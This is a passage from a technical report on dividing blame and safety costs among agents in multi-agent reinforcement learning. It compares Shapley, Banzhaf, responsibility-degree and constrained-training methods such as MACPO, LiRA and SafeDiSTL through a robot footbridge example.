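The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. The Banzhaf index, a similar rule from the study of weighted voting, gives every group $S$ the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$, as if each other agent were present with probability 1/2. In the example above, a taker changes the outcome in half of the groups it could join, so its Banzhaf index is 6. The three indices sum to 18, more than the loss.

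### How close each agent came to being pivotal

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper first published in 2004, ask a different question. They start from an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, yet it seems wrong that nobody caused it. Their degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make this voter's choice decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter's degree is 1.

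On the bridge with $m = 2$ and three takers, a taker becomes pivotal only if one of the others switches to the long route, so each taker's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The sum of these degrees isn't meaningful, and each degree measures responsibility for the collapse regardless of the size of the loss.

| Case | Difference cost per taker | Shapley share | Banzhaf index | Degree of responsibility |
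|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at 1, three takers | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Fails at 2, three takers | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1/2 |
| Fails at 3, three takers | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fails at 2, four takers | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 1/3 |

The difference cost is how much harm one robot could have prevented alone. The degree of responsibility indicates how far the robot was from being able to prevent the harm alone. The Shapley share is each robot's part of the loss when the whole loss is divided among the takers and identical robots receive equal parts. It is 4 in the first three rows because three identical takers split a loss of 12 equally, whatever the threshold.

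Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, an agent's degree of responsibility also depends on how much detail the causal model contains. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that records which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, although Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if the bridge fell under the second robot before the third arrived, the third robot's degree would be 0 in a model that records arrival times.

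Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, including facts the agent didn't know. In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Chockler and Halpern define blame roughly as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew, so each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

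Taking expectations also changes the picture on the bridge. Suppose a robot takes the shortcut without knowing what the other three will do, and each of them takes it with probability $p$. For $m = 2$:

| $p$ | Expected difference cost | Expected Shapley share | Expected degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.13 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 0.39 |

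Unlike the difference cost, the other two measures are more than ten times as high in a very reckless team as in a very careful one. This makes them more useful for identifying which robots are taking part in something dangerous.

### Learning from Shapley values

Li and colleagues used the Shapley value as a training signal. Like COMA, their method trains a central critic. To measure a group's contribution, it replaces the actions of all agents in the group with default actions and measures how much the critic's estimate falls. An agent's marginal contribution to a group is the difference between the group's contribution with the agent and without it. The agent's Shapley value is the weighted average of these differences, and the method uses it to update the agent's policy.

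The calculation grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can join in about 3.6 million orders. Evaluating each group once and reusing the result reduces this to 1,024 evaluations, but 20 agents need more than a million, and the calculation has to be repeated at every time step. Li and colleagues instead sample a limited number of groups at each step, so the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of agents. They report better results than existing methods on StarCraft II, with the largest gains on the hardest scenarios.

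Sampling reduces the number of evaluations but doesn't make each one more accurate. Most of the groups correspond to situations that the team rarely encounters, such as seven of ten units taking the default action in the middle of a battle. A learned critic is likely to be least reliable in those situations, and the Shapley value gives them most of the weight. For each agent, the group that contains all the others, and so matches what happened, gets a weight of only $1/n$. With language models, each evaluation may require running the whole team again. *Who Deserves the Reward?* calls the full calculation intractable for this reason and removes only one agent at a time.

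*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using the full Shapley value to assign credit in teams of language models, with negative values marking agents that made the team worse. If two agents give the same correct answer, they share the credit equally under Shapley values, because each comes before the other in half of the orders in which agents can be added to the team. The paper argues that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit, which is true of difference rewards but not of Shapley values.

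A newer method, HIS, splits half of the team's value equally among the agents and divides the other half according to their estimated Shapley values. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare this to a base salary plus a performance bonus in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*. A network estimates how much an agent adds to a group, and HIS averages these estimates over sampled groups, using stored experience from earlier in training. The network's input contains only the actions of the group and the agent, so nobody has to specify a default action for the absent agents, but it is unclear what those agents are supposed to be doing.

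The equal half makes training more stable when the Shapley estimates are poor, but when the loss is a harm, it also penalizes agents that did not cause it. When three robots take the bridge, the Shapley half penalizes each of them by 2. The equal half penalizes every robot by a further 1.5, including the one on the long route, which had nothing to do with the collapse.

Ding and colleagues also state that, in a large class of games, no agent could do better by leaving the team, but this is false for some games in the class. Suppose one agent produces 10 alone, another produces nothing alone, and together they produce 10. This game belongs to the class, but the hybrid rule gives the first agent $2.5 + 5 = 7.5$, so it would gain by leaving. The method performed well on simulated robotics tasks, so the weak theory may not matter much in practice, but the theory doesn't justify calling the shares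 fair.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid evaluating groups altogether. Their "Shapley Machines" learn a value for each agent while enforcing some of the Shapley value's properties. The individual values must sum to the team's value, the networks must treat agents interchangeably, and training targets combine rewards over several time spans, which the paper derives from linearity. Each agent's reward is the team reward minus the part that the other agents' values already explain:

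$$r_i = R_t - \sum_{j \ne i}\big[V_j(s_t) - \gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Wang and colleagues tested this in teams where some members had been trained by other methods and couldn't be controlled. Shapley Machines usually learned better than "Banzhaf Machines", which don't require values to sum to the total, but the difference was sometimes small. With unfamiliar types of teammate, the Banzhaf version often did as well or better, so learning evidently doesn't require values that sum to the total.

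The paper offers a proof that the learned values are Shapley values, but that conclusion seems too strong. An equal split of the team's value also sums to the total, treats agents interchangeably and is linear, so only nullity excludes it. Wang and colleagues treat nullity as part of their mathematical description of the team, but nothing in the training procedure enforces it. The learned values could therefore satisfy every condition the algorithm imposes without reflecting what each agent contributed.

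### Blame as room for improvement

A default action is a natural comparison on a footbridge, but in a long task there may be no single action that counts as careful. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the agents with the best they could have done. Let $J(\pi)$ be the team's expected return under the joint policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^b$ be the policy the team actually follows. For any group $S$, they define

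$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b)$$

For a group of agents $S$, $\Delta_S$ is how much the team would gain if the members of $S$ switched to the best policies available to them while everyone else kept their current policies. When $S$ is the whole team, $\Delta_S$ is the team's total inefficiency, written $\Delta$. The problem is to divide $\Delta$ into an amount of blame for each agent.

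They study five rules, including marginal contribution, which assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made alone, $\Delta_i$. This is a difference cost whose default is the agent's best response to the others. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index use the formulas above, with $\Delta_S$ in place of $v(S)$. "Max-efficient rationality" assigns as much blame as possible without assigning any group more than the improvement it could have made. It adapts the core, a game theory concept that sets limits for every group. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) applies the core to training rewards, where the limits are minimum credits instead of maximum blame.

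The fifth rule, average participation, is their own. It goes through every non-empty group, divides that group's possible improvement equally among its contributing members, and averages the results:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1}\sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta_T}{\text{number of contributing agents in } T}$$

Agents that don't contribute get no blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues call the contributing agents "pivotal", using the word more broadly than it is used elsewhere in this report. In their sense, an agent is pivotal if adding it to at least one group would increase the improvement that group could achieve, even if the agent could change nothing alone.

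On the bridge with $m = 2$ and three takers, no robot can save the bridge alone, but any two takers can. The rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Blame per taker | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 2.13 | 6.4 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 12 |
| Banzhaf index | 6 | 18 |

### Why no rule has every desirable property

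Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can meet four reasonable demands at once:

- The blame sums to the team's inefficiency.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- An agent that contributes nothing gets none.
- An agent's blame never rises because it switched to a policy that is at least as good for the team, with the others' policies fixed.

They call the last demand performance monotonicity. Any aligned cost satisfies it by definition.

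The proof uses a game with two agents and one decision. Each agent chooses 0, 1 or 2, and the table shows the team's reward.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first both agents play 0. The team gets 0 when it could have had 2, so the inefficiency is 2. Either agent could have fixed this alone by playing 2. They contribute equally, so each must get half the blame, which is 1.

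Now agent 1 switches to action 1, which raises the reward to 0.9 and lowers the inefficiency to 1.1. The reward is 0.9 whatever agent 2 plays, so agent 2 contributes nothing to the inefficiency and must get no blame. Agent 1 must therefore get all 1.1. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the team's result.

A rule that divides the remaining damage among those who could still prevent it can concentrate the blame on an agent who helped. This could easily happen in practice. Suppose either of two technicians could fully repair a leaking pipe, and one of them puts on a temporary clamp that only that technician can remove. The leak is smaller, but only the technician who added the clamp can now finish the repair, so the rule concentrates the blame on that technician.

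Each rule therefore fails at least one requirement. The Shapley value violates performance monotonicity, and the blame assigned by marginal contribution may not add up to the correct total. An equal split of the inefficiency would blame agents that contributed nothing, but it would satisfy the other three requirements. Average participation meets weaker versions of two requirements. Its total is the average improvement over all groups, which can be well below the full inefficiency. It also guarantees that an agent's blame won't rise after an improvement, but only if the set of contributing agents stays the same. In the proof, agent 2 drops out of that set, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

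### Testing the rules

In the first experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, two agents jointly steer one figure across a grid with penalized and dangerous cells. The first agent chooses the moves but sometimes misjudges the dangers. The second can override a move with a better one, but incurs a small penalty for doing so. To decide when to intervene, it uses a model of how often the first agent behaves sensibly.

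The researchers varied the accuracy of the second agent's model of its partner. The second agent does the best it can for the team when this model is correct, so a rule that rewards good performance should assign it the least blame then. Marginal contribution and average participation met this requirement, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not. An agent trying to minimise its Shapley blame would have done better with a wrong model of its partner.

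The second experiment tested coordination. Four agents move through a graph, choosing the upper or lower level at each step. The team gains 1 when enough agents choose the lower level and loses 1 otherwise, but all four always choose the upper level. The agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the combined weight on the lower level must reach a threshold of 1, 7, 9 or 10. At least one, two, three or four agents must therefore change their behaviour together. Applying each rule's formula to these weights gives the following totals, as percentages of the team's inefficiency:

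| Fewest agents who must change | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 125 | 33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 7 |

The published results show the same pattern. Marginal contribution assigns each of the four agents full blame when a change by any one of them would have prevented the failure, so the total is four times too large. It assigns no blame when two agents would have had to change. Average participation always assigns some blame, but the total shrinks as prevention requires more agents to change, which is a drawback for measuring collective risk.

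Only the Shapley value always accounts for the whole failure. Its division also reflects the agents' weights. When at least two agents must change, the agent with weight 4 gets 58% of the blame, the agent with weight 3 gets 25%, and the other two get about 8% each, although all four behaved identically.

These comparisons assume that the investigator knows every agent's policy. In practice, the investigator has to estimate the policies from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a single best estimate typically leads to too much blame for some agents, and that the error grows with the uncertainty. They also built cautious versions of the methods, which never assign an agent more blame than it would get if its policy were known. These versions assign less blame as uncertainty grows, and cautious marginal contribution soon assigns none. They also take longer to compute. For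 the four agents in the graph, the ordinary Shapley value took about 2 seconds and the cautious version about 92.

All five rules assign blame based only on consequences, a limitation Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge. In one example, a driver runs a stop sign and causes a crash that no other action by this driver would have prevented. The other driver was obeying the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. Judging only by consequences puts more blame on the law-abiding driver.

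### Shares of a probability

Dividing a loss is harder when chance is involved, because some harm may happen however well everyone behaves. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide only the avoidable part of the harm's probability. For each group of agents, the method assumes that the agents outside it do whatever makes the harm least likely.

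In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had it braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash depends on which cars behave as they did and which brake instead:

| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
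| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$\tfrac12(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.64$$

The second car's share is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, because a crash probability of 0.12 was unavoidable. The definition by Triantafyllou and colleagues gives the same shares because it uses the same steps in reverse order. They start with the team's real behaviour and improve one agent at a time, whereas Mu and Najib start with the best behaviour and make it worse one agent at a time.

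The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop. That makes sense if the cars' abilities are fixed, but it could reward an owner for neglecting the brakes. If the first car had been as bad at stopping as the second, its share would have halved to 0.32. To avoid this, the model would have to include the earlier decision to drive with poor brakes.

Mu and Najib also let agents trade expected reward against these shares of responsibility when choosing their strategies. They show that stable combinations of strategies can be found in PSPACE, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The running time may still be very long, because calculating a Shapley share involves going through every group of agents.

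### When nobody is responsible, or several agents are

Some writers on responsibility decide only whether each agent is responsible, not how much. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap if no agent meets this condition, and diffusion of responsibility if several do, in which case each may blame the others.

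The footbridge can produce both. When all four robots are needed to bring it down ($m = 4$), any robot could have guaranteed the bridge's safety by taking the long route, so all four are responsible if it falls. At any lower threshold, nobody is responsible if it falls, because no robot could have guaranteed the bridge's safety when the other three could bring it down on their own.

Jiang and Naumov point out that making decisions in a fixed order can help avoid a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible for a failure, as long as each agent knows the earlier choices. In their example, a dance team must send a woman and a man in matching colours to a ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately and all pick different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible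 if the team fails. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible, because she can always match one of the men and neither man can guarantee a match.

Having the robots choose in order doesn't always close the responsibility gap. Suppose the bridge fails under two robots, and the first two both take the shortcut. Neither could have guaranteed safety by staying off, since a later robot might still have joined the other one. By the time the third robot chooses, the bridge has already failed. The gap would close if one robot chose last and had the power to turn the others back. Changing who decides, and when, may be more useful than finding a better formula for dividing the blame afterwards.

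Checking a large system for these problems is hard. Jiang and Naumov study decision rules written as logical formulas, with the agents acting in a fixed order. They prove that deciding whether a rule is free of diffusion is $\Pi_2$-complete, which makes it as hard as any question of the form "for every $x$, is there a $y$ such that…?" Ruling out gaps is $\Pi_3$-complete, which adds a "for every $z$" to the end of that form. Ruling out both problems together is only $\Pi_2$-complete, one level lower than ruling out gaps alone.

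Their definition is also of limited use for collective risk because, under it, an agent is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the loss would not happen. On the snowy road, neither car could guarantee that there would be no crash, so neither would be responsible even though both chose not to brake. Mu and Najib's shares avoid this problem because a car can be responsible for making a crash more likely.

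### A fair share can be a poor training signal

The Shapley value's failure to reward improvement isn't limited to comparisons with the best policy. It also appears with a fixed default action. For two agents, if agent 1 switches from $a_1$ to $a_1'$, its Shapley share changes by

$$\tfrac12\big[C(a_1', a_2) - C(a_1, a_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[C(a_1', d_2) - C(a_1, d_2)\big]$$

The first half is the real effect on the team, and the second is the effect in an imaginary team where agent 2 takes its default action.

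Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian while another car follows close behind, and the default for the second car is to be absent. The expected costs are:

| First car's action | Second car present | Second car absent |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 10 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 7 | 6 |

Hard braking raises the expected cost by 3 when the second car is present, but would lower it by 6 if that car were absent. The first car's Shapley share changes by the average of these, −1.5, so a car that learned from its share would brake hard and make the real outcome worse. If it learned from a difference cost, it would brake gently. In larger teams, the comparison with every other agent present has a weight of only $1/n$, so the hypothetical comparisons with some agents absent can matter even more.

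Misalignment can help where every aligned cost is flat. When all four robots are on a bridge that fails under two or more, each robot's Shapley share is 3, and a robot that leaves alone reduces its own share to 0. Like the penalty based on removing two robots at once, this incentive is useful only if enough of the others leave too. If only one robot leaves, each remaining robot's share rises from 3 to 4.

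Dividing a loss fairly after the event and giving agents a good training signal are therefore different aims. An investigator divides a loss that has already happened, so the shares should add up to the whole loss, with nothing charged to agents that didn't contribute. A learning agent uses its signal to choose its next action, so an action that lowers the joint loss should never raise the agent's own penalty. Where these aims conflict, a designer can train the robots on difference costs and bill their owners according to Shapley values. This works only if the agents don't also learn to minimise the bill.

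## Giving each agent its own safety cost

A designer who penalizes robots for harm, whether through difference costs or Shapley shares, still has to decide how much harm is acceptable and how heavily to weigh it against the team's work. In constrained training, the designer sets only the limit on harm, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weight until the team stays within that limit. Early methods gave every agent the same safety cost, but several newer ones divide it among the agents.

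### A price that rises with the harm

In a constrained Markov game, the team maximises its expected reward $R$ while keeping its expected shared cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d$$

The usual method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward. The agents train on $R - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is called the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost $\hat C$ with the budget and updates the multiplier with a step size $\beta$:

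$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta(\hat C - d)\big)$$

Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the penalty for violating the constraint. It rises while the team is over its budget and falls when the team is under it.

Suppose the footbridge fails under two robots ($m = 2$), each shortcut saves time worth 1 to the team, and the budget is an expected loss of 0.6, or a 5% chance of collapse. First, consider a planner that controls all four robots. At a price of zero, it sends all four over the bridge, for a reward of 4 and a loss of 12. With $\beta = 0.01$, each such round raises the price by 0.114. Once the price passes 0.25, the planner does better by sending only one robot, for a reward of 1 and no loss. The price then falls by 0.006 per update until the planner switches back. In the long run, it sends all four robots in one round out of 20 and one robot in the other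 19, which uses exactly the 5% budget and earns 1.15 per round on average.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this method can in principle reach the best possible reward within the budget, as long as some policy stays strictly below the budget. The result depends on combining policies, as the planner does here. Four robots that choose independently can't copy that combination, because it requires them all to cross in the same runs. Their best option within the budget is for one robot to always cross and the others to cross rarely, which gives a reward of about 1.05. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) bounds the gap that remains when the agents' policies have a restricted form, such as a neural network.

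Robots that learn individually have a more serious problem. If all four take the shortcut in every run, the multiplier keeps rising because the team is over budget. But no robot is pivotal, so the cost difference between its choices is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. A larger multiplier also doesn't make the cost easier to learn from, because it scales the noise as much as the signal. It changes only how heavily the cost weighs against the reward.

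With a budget of zero, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because measured harm is never negative. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the gradient grows with the multiplier, which makes training unstable. Their method, Def-MARL, doesn't use a multiplier. It caps the task cost, trains the agents to meet both the cap and the safety limit, and looks for the lowest cap at which they can do both. It subtracts the cap from the task cost instead of multiplying the harm by it, so the cap doesn't inflate the gradient.

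### Separate budgets and the team's budget

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) use the example of two cars to explain why safe individual behaviour isn't enough. Each car may be driving safely by its own standards when both decide to cross an unprotected junction, unaware of each other. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, their paper, introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two of the standard algorithms for constrained teams.

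In the mathematical model, all agents share a reward, but each has its own costs and limits. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so other agents affect it only by changing later states. In the experiments, however, each agent controls some of the joints of a shared simulated robot or pair of robots. In one set of tasks, the cost is 1 whenever the robot's torso comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or the robot topples over. This formula doesn't distinguish between agents, so in effect they share a cost.

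MACPO updates the agents one at a time, in random order. Each agent looks for a policy that raises the team's reward, given the changes earlier agents have made. The new policy must stay close to the old one and keep the agent's estimated cost within its limit. If the update breaks the limit, a recovery step reduces the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the hard limits with multipliers. Each agent has its own multipliers, which start from zero at every round and adjust over a few steps (five in the experiments). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian usually takes less computing time and is easier to implement, but doesn't guarantee that the agents meet hard limits.

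Both algorithms quickly learned to keep costs low, while three unconstrained methods largely failed to stay within the limits. Safety traded off against reward, since neither algorithm earned more reward than the best unconstrained method on any task.

Gu and colleagues also give a proof that an idealised version of MACPO stays within every limit throughout training if it starts within them, but one step doesn't hold in general. That step bounds the rise in an agent's cost by the effect of the agent's own policy change, plus an allowance for how far all the agents' policies have moved. The allowance is proportional to how much the agent can influence its own cost. Suppose robot A incurs a cost of 1 whenever robot B blocks its path, and A can't affect how often this happens. The bound then implies that A's cost can't rise, but B can raise it by blocking the path more often.

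The practical algorithm has a related weakness when the cost is shared. Each agent checks its planned change against the cost measured before anyone updated. If the cost is 8 and the limit is 10, the check allows each of four agents to add 2. If those effects add up, the cost rises to 16. The algorithm keeps each step small and can correct an overshoot in the next round, which may be why costs stayed low in the experiments.

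Separate limits do enforce a team budget under two conditions. In every run, the individual costs $c_i$ must add up to at least the shared cost, and the individual limits $d_i$ must add up to no more than the team's. Then

$$E[C] \;\le\; \sum_i E[c_i] \;\le\; \sum_i d_i \;\le\; d$$

Difference costs can violate the first condition by a wide margin. On the bridge with $m = 2$, if each robot takes the shortcut 90% of the time, each has an expected difference cost of about 0.29, because it is rarely pivotal. All four robots would meet individual limits of 0.3, which add up to 1.2, but the team's expected loss is 11.96.

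When both conditions hold, separate limits can still be stricter than they need to be. Suppose the team's budget is 8 and each of four robots has a limit of 2. If one robot causes a cost of 6 and the others cause none, the team is within its budget, but that robot exceeds its own limit. Ruling out this team may be a serious mistake if that robot does the one job that can't be done safely.

The number of collisions that per-agent limits allow also depends on how costs are counted. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) gives every agent the same limit on a cost based on collisions. If each collision between two agents counts against both, five agents with a limit of 2 each can have at most five such collisions on average, rather than the ten allowed if each counted against only one agent.

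The budget doesn't need dividing if we define the team's violation, as Zhang and colleagues do, as the largest violation by any one agent, because the team is then safe exactly when every agent is. This works for hazards that some agent can observe itself, such as flying too close to another drone, but not for a bridge whose total load no robot can detect.

### Charging the agent that can most easily give way

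Giving each agent its own multiplier doesn't settle how to divide a shared cost. If every multiplier starts at the same value and is updated from the same total by the same rule, the multipliers stay equal. If they start at different values, the differences between them reflect those starting values, not the agents' behaviour.

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, separate the two questions. Their method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier, which rises and falls with the team's total cost, and gives each agent a share $\rho_i$ of the resulting penalty. The shares add up to one. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ trains on

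$$r_i - n\,\lambda\,\rho_i\, C$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward. With two robots, a multiplier of 3 and shares of 80% and 20%, the first robot faces a price of 4.8 and the second a price of 1.2. Equal shares would give both a price of 3.

LiRA chooses the shares that produce the highest total reward. In Cao and colleagues' example, two robots meet at a narrow corridor and either could wait. Only one carries an urgent package, so the other should face the higher penalty and give way. To find such shares during training, LiRA copies the current learners, trains the copies for a few updates, and measures the total reward they then earn. It adjusts the shares accordingly, discards the copies, and continues with the original learners.

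Cao and colleagues prove that in a class of well-behaved convex games, changing the shares moves the agents from one equilibrium to another without changing any cost that is already at its limit. Total reward can differ between these equilibria. Neural networks don't satisfy the proof's assumptions, but in four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, LiRA had the highest average total reward, with gains of up to 29% over equal shares and separate multipliers. In one task, three buildings shared a limit on grid electricity. Two of them were cooling their rooms too much, and LiRA gave them larger shares. They cooled less, their comfort improved, and the district used less electricity.

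For a fixed set of shares, each agent's cost is a positive multiple of $C$, so it stays aligned with the shared cost. It is also just as noisy, because it still depends on what the other agents do. A large share is not evidence that an agent is to blame. For example, the robot without an urgent package would be no more responsible for a collision than the other robot.

### SafeDiSTL: charging by influence

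Other methods try to divide the cost according to what each agent did. *Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Population* (Ling, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for large populations of interchangeable agents, such as hundreds of identical vehicles. When agents are interchangeable, the cost depends only on how many are in each place and what they are doing there, so the method can work with these counts instead of tracking individuals. The footbridge is a simple case, because only the number of robots on it matters.

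*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) is meant for teams whose members aren't interchangeable. In its main example, three robots push a heavy payload around an obstacle. One may need to push sideways while the other two push forwards. If the payload hits the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, their corrections can conflict and leave them deadlocked.

SafeDiSTL starts from a safety requirement written in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "the payload never touches an obstacle". Each requirement has a numerical margin, which is positive when the team meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. The total cost of a run is the size of the worst violation. SafeDiSTL spreads this cost over the run: whenever the violation reaches a new maximum, it adds a cost equal to the increase. If the payload overlaps the obstacle's safety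 zone by 0, 2, 1 and 3 centimetres at four successive moments, the costs are 0, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst violation of 3.

The next step divides each charge. After a run, SafeDiSTL works backwards through a differentiable simulator to find how strongly the worst violation would respond to a small change in each agent's action at each moment. Write $z_{i,t}$ for the size of that response. Agent $i$'s share of the charge at time $t$ is

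$$w_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}$$

With $n$ agents and a new safety cost of $\Delta c_t$, agent $i$ receives a cost of $n\, w_{i,t}\, \Delta c_t$. For example, if three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the new cost is 2, they receive costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which average to the original 2.

Each agent then learns from the team's reward minus $\lambda$ times its own share of the safety cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts to the run's total cost. This is a sensible safeguard because a mistake in dividing the cost may give agents the wrong learning signal, but it can't make an unsafe team appear to meet its budget.

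### Did dividing the cost help?

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three tasks, with six training runs per method. In the transport task, a run was a safe success if the robots delivered the payload without touching an obstacle. In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through two gaps and gather at a destination without losing their communication links. In the traffic task, six regions controlled how many vehicles they released into a shared centre, which had to stay below a congestion limit.

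SafeDiSTL did better than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in every task on the main measure, safe success rate. With one obstacle, its rate was 35.6%, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 0% for MACPO. These methods differ from SafeDiSTL in several ways, including how they count the cost and whether the agents share one network, so a better test of how SafeDiSTL divides the cost is to give every agent an equal share instead.

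Zheng and colleagues ran four versions with equal shares, combining two ways of counting the cost with two ways of updating the multiplier. With equal shares, the factor $n$ makes each agent's cost equal to the full team cost. The table compares SafeDiSTL with whichever of the four had the most safe successes on each task.

| Task | Safe success, SafeDiSTL | Safe success, best equal split | Met the safety requirement, SafeDiSTL | Met the safety requirement, same equal split |
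|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 35.6% | 5.6% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Transport, two obstacles | 16.2% | 4.1% | 55.4% | 73.3% |
| Transport, three obstacles | 3.5% | 0.6% | 17.4% | 70.8% |
| Navigation | 43.9% | 12.0% | 54.7% | 90.4% |

The differences in safe success are large, even though the comparison favours the equal splits by using the best one for each task. The equal split that did best in transport with one obstacle had a safe success rate of only 0.4% in navigation.

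The last two columns show that SafeDiSTL's advantage came mostly from helping agents finish the task under a safety penalty. Giving each agent its own safety cost didn't consistently make them safer. In three of the four rows, agents trained with the equal split broke the safety requirement less often than SafeDiSTL's did, usually because they didn't get far with the task. With three obstacles, the equal-split agents kept the payload clear in 71% of runs but delivered it in fewer than 2%. SafeDiSTL's agents delivered it more often but hit something in more than four runs out of five.

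In the traffic task, an equal split did better than SafeDiSTL. With the equal split, the team completed 78.6% as many trips as a team with no constraint, compared with 71.4% with SafeDiSTL. Congestion was similarly low with both. Vehicles spent 7.9% as much time in the centre with the equal split as they did with no constraint, and 8.8% as much with SafeDiSTL. The six regions contribute about equally to filling the centre, so there may have been little to gain from distinguishing between them.

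### What influence leaves out

Sensitivity measures how much an agent's action matters, but not whether it helps or harms. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A robot that pushes the payload away from the obstacle may get the largest share of the cost because its push makes so much difference.

A robot assigned a large share of the safety cost can still learn the right behavior. If its share is fixed, steering harder reduces the violation and therefore the robot's cost. The danger is that steering harder also increases its share. Suppose one robot steers with effort $u$ and reduces the violation to $10 - u^2$. Its sensitivity is then $2u$, and suppose the other robot's is 6.

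| Steering effort | Violation | Robot's share | Robot's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 25% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 40% | 4.8 |

By steering harder, the robot cuts the violation by a third, but its own payment goes up. The signal isn't aligned.

Zheng and colleagues also note that their shares don't give an unbiased estimate of the shared cost's gradient, even though the shares always average to the right total. In the example, SafeDiSTL moves part of the cost from one robot to the other, and the amount depends on what the first robot does, so it doesn't average out as a baseline would.

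An agent can also have influence without having done anything. Suppose four robots can each put between 0 and 1 unit of load on a bridge that can hold 1 unit. Three put on a full unit and the fourth stays off, so the bridge is overloaded by 2 units. A small change in any robot's load would change the overload by the same amount, so all four have equal sensitivities and each is assigned a cost of 2, including the one that stayed off. A Shapley division with zero load as the default would assign that robot no cost.

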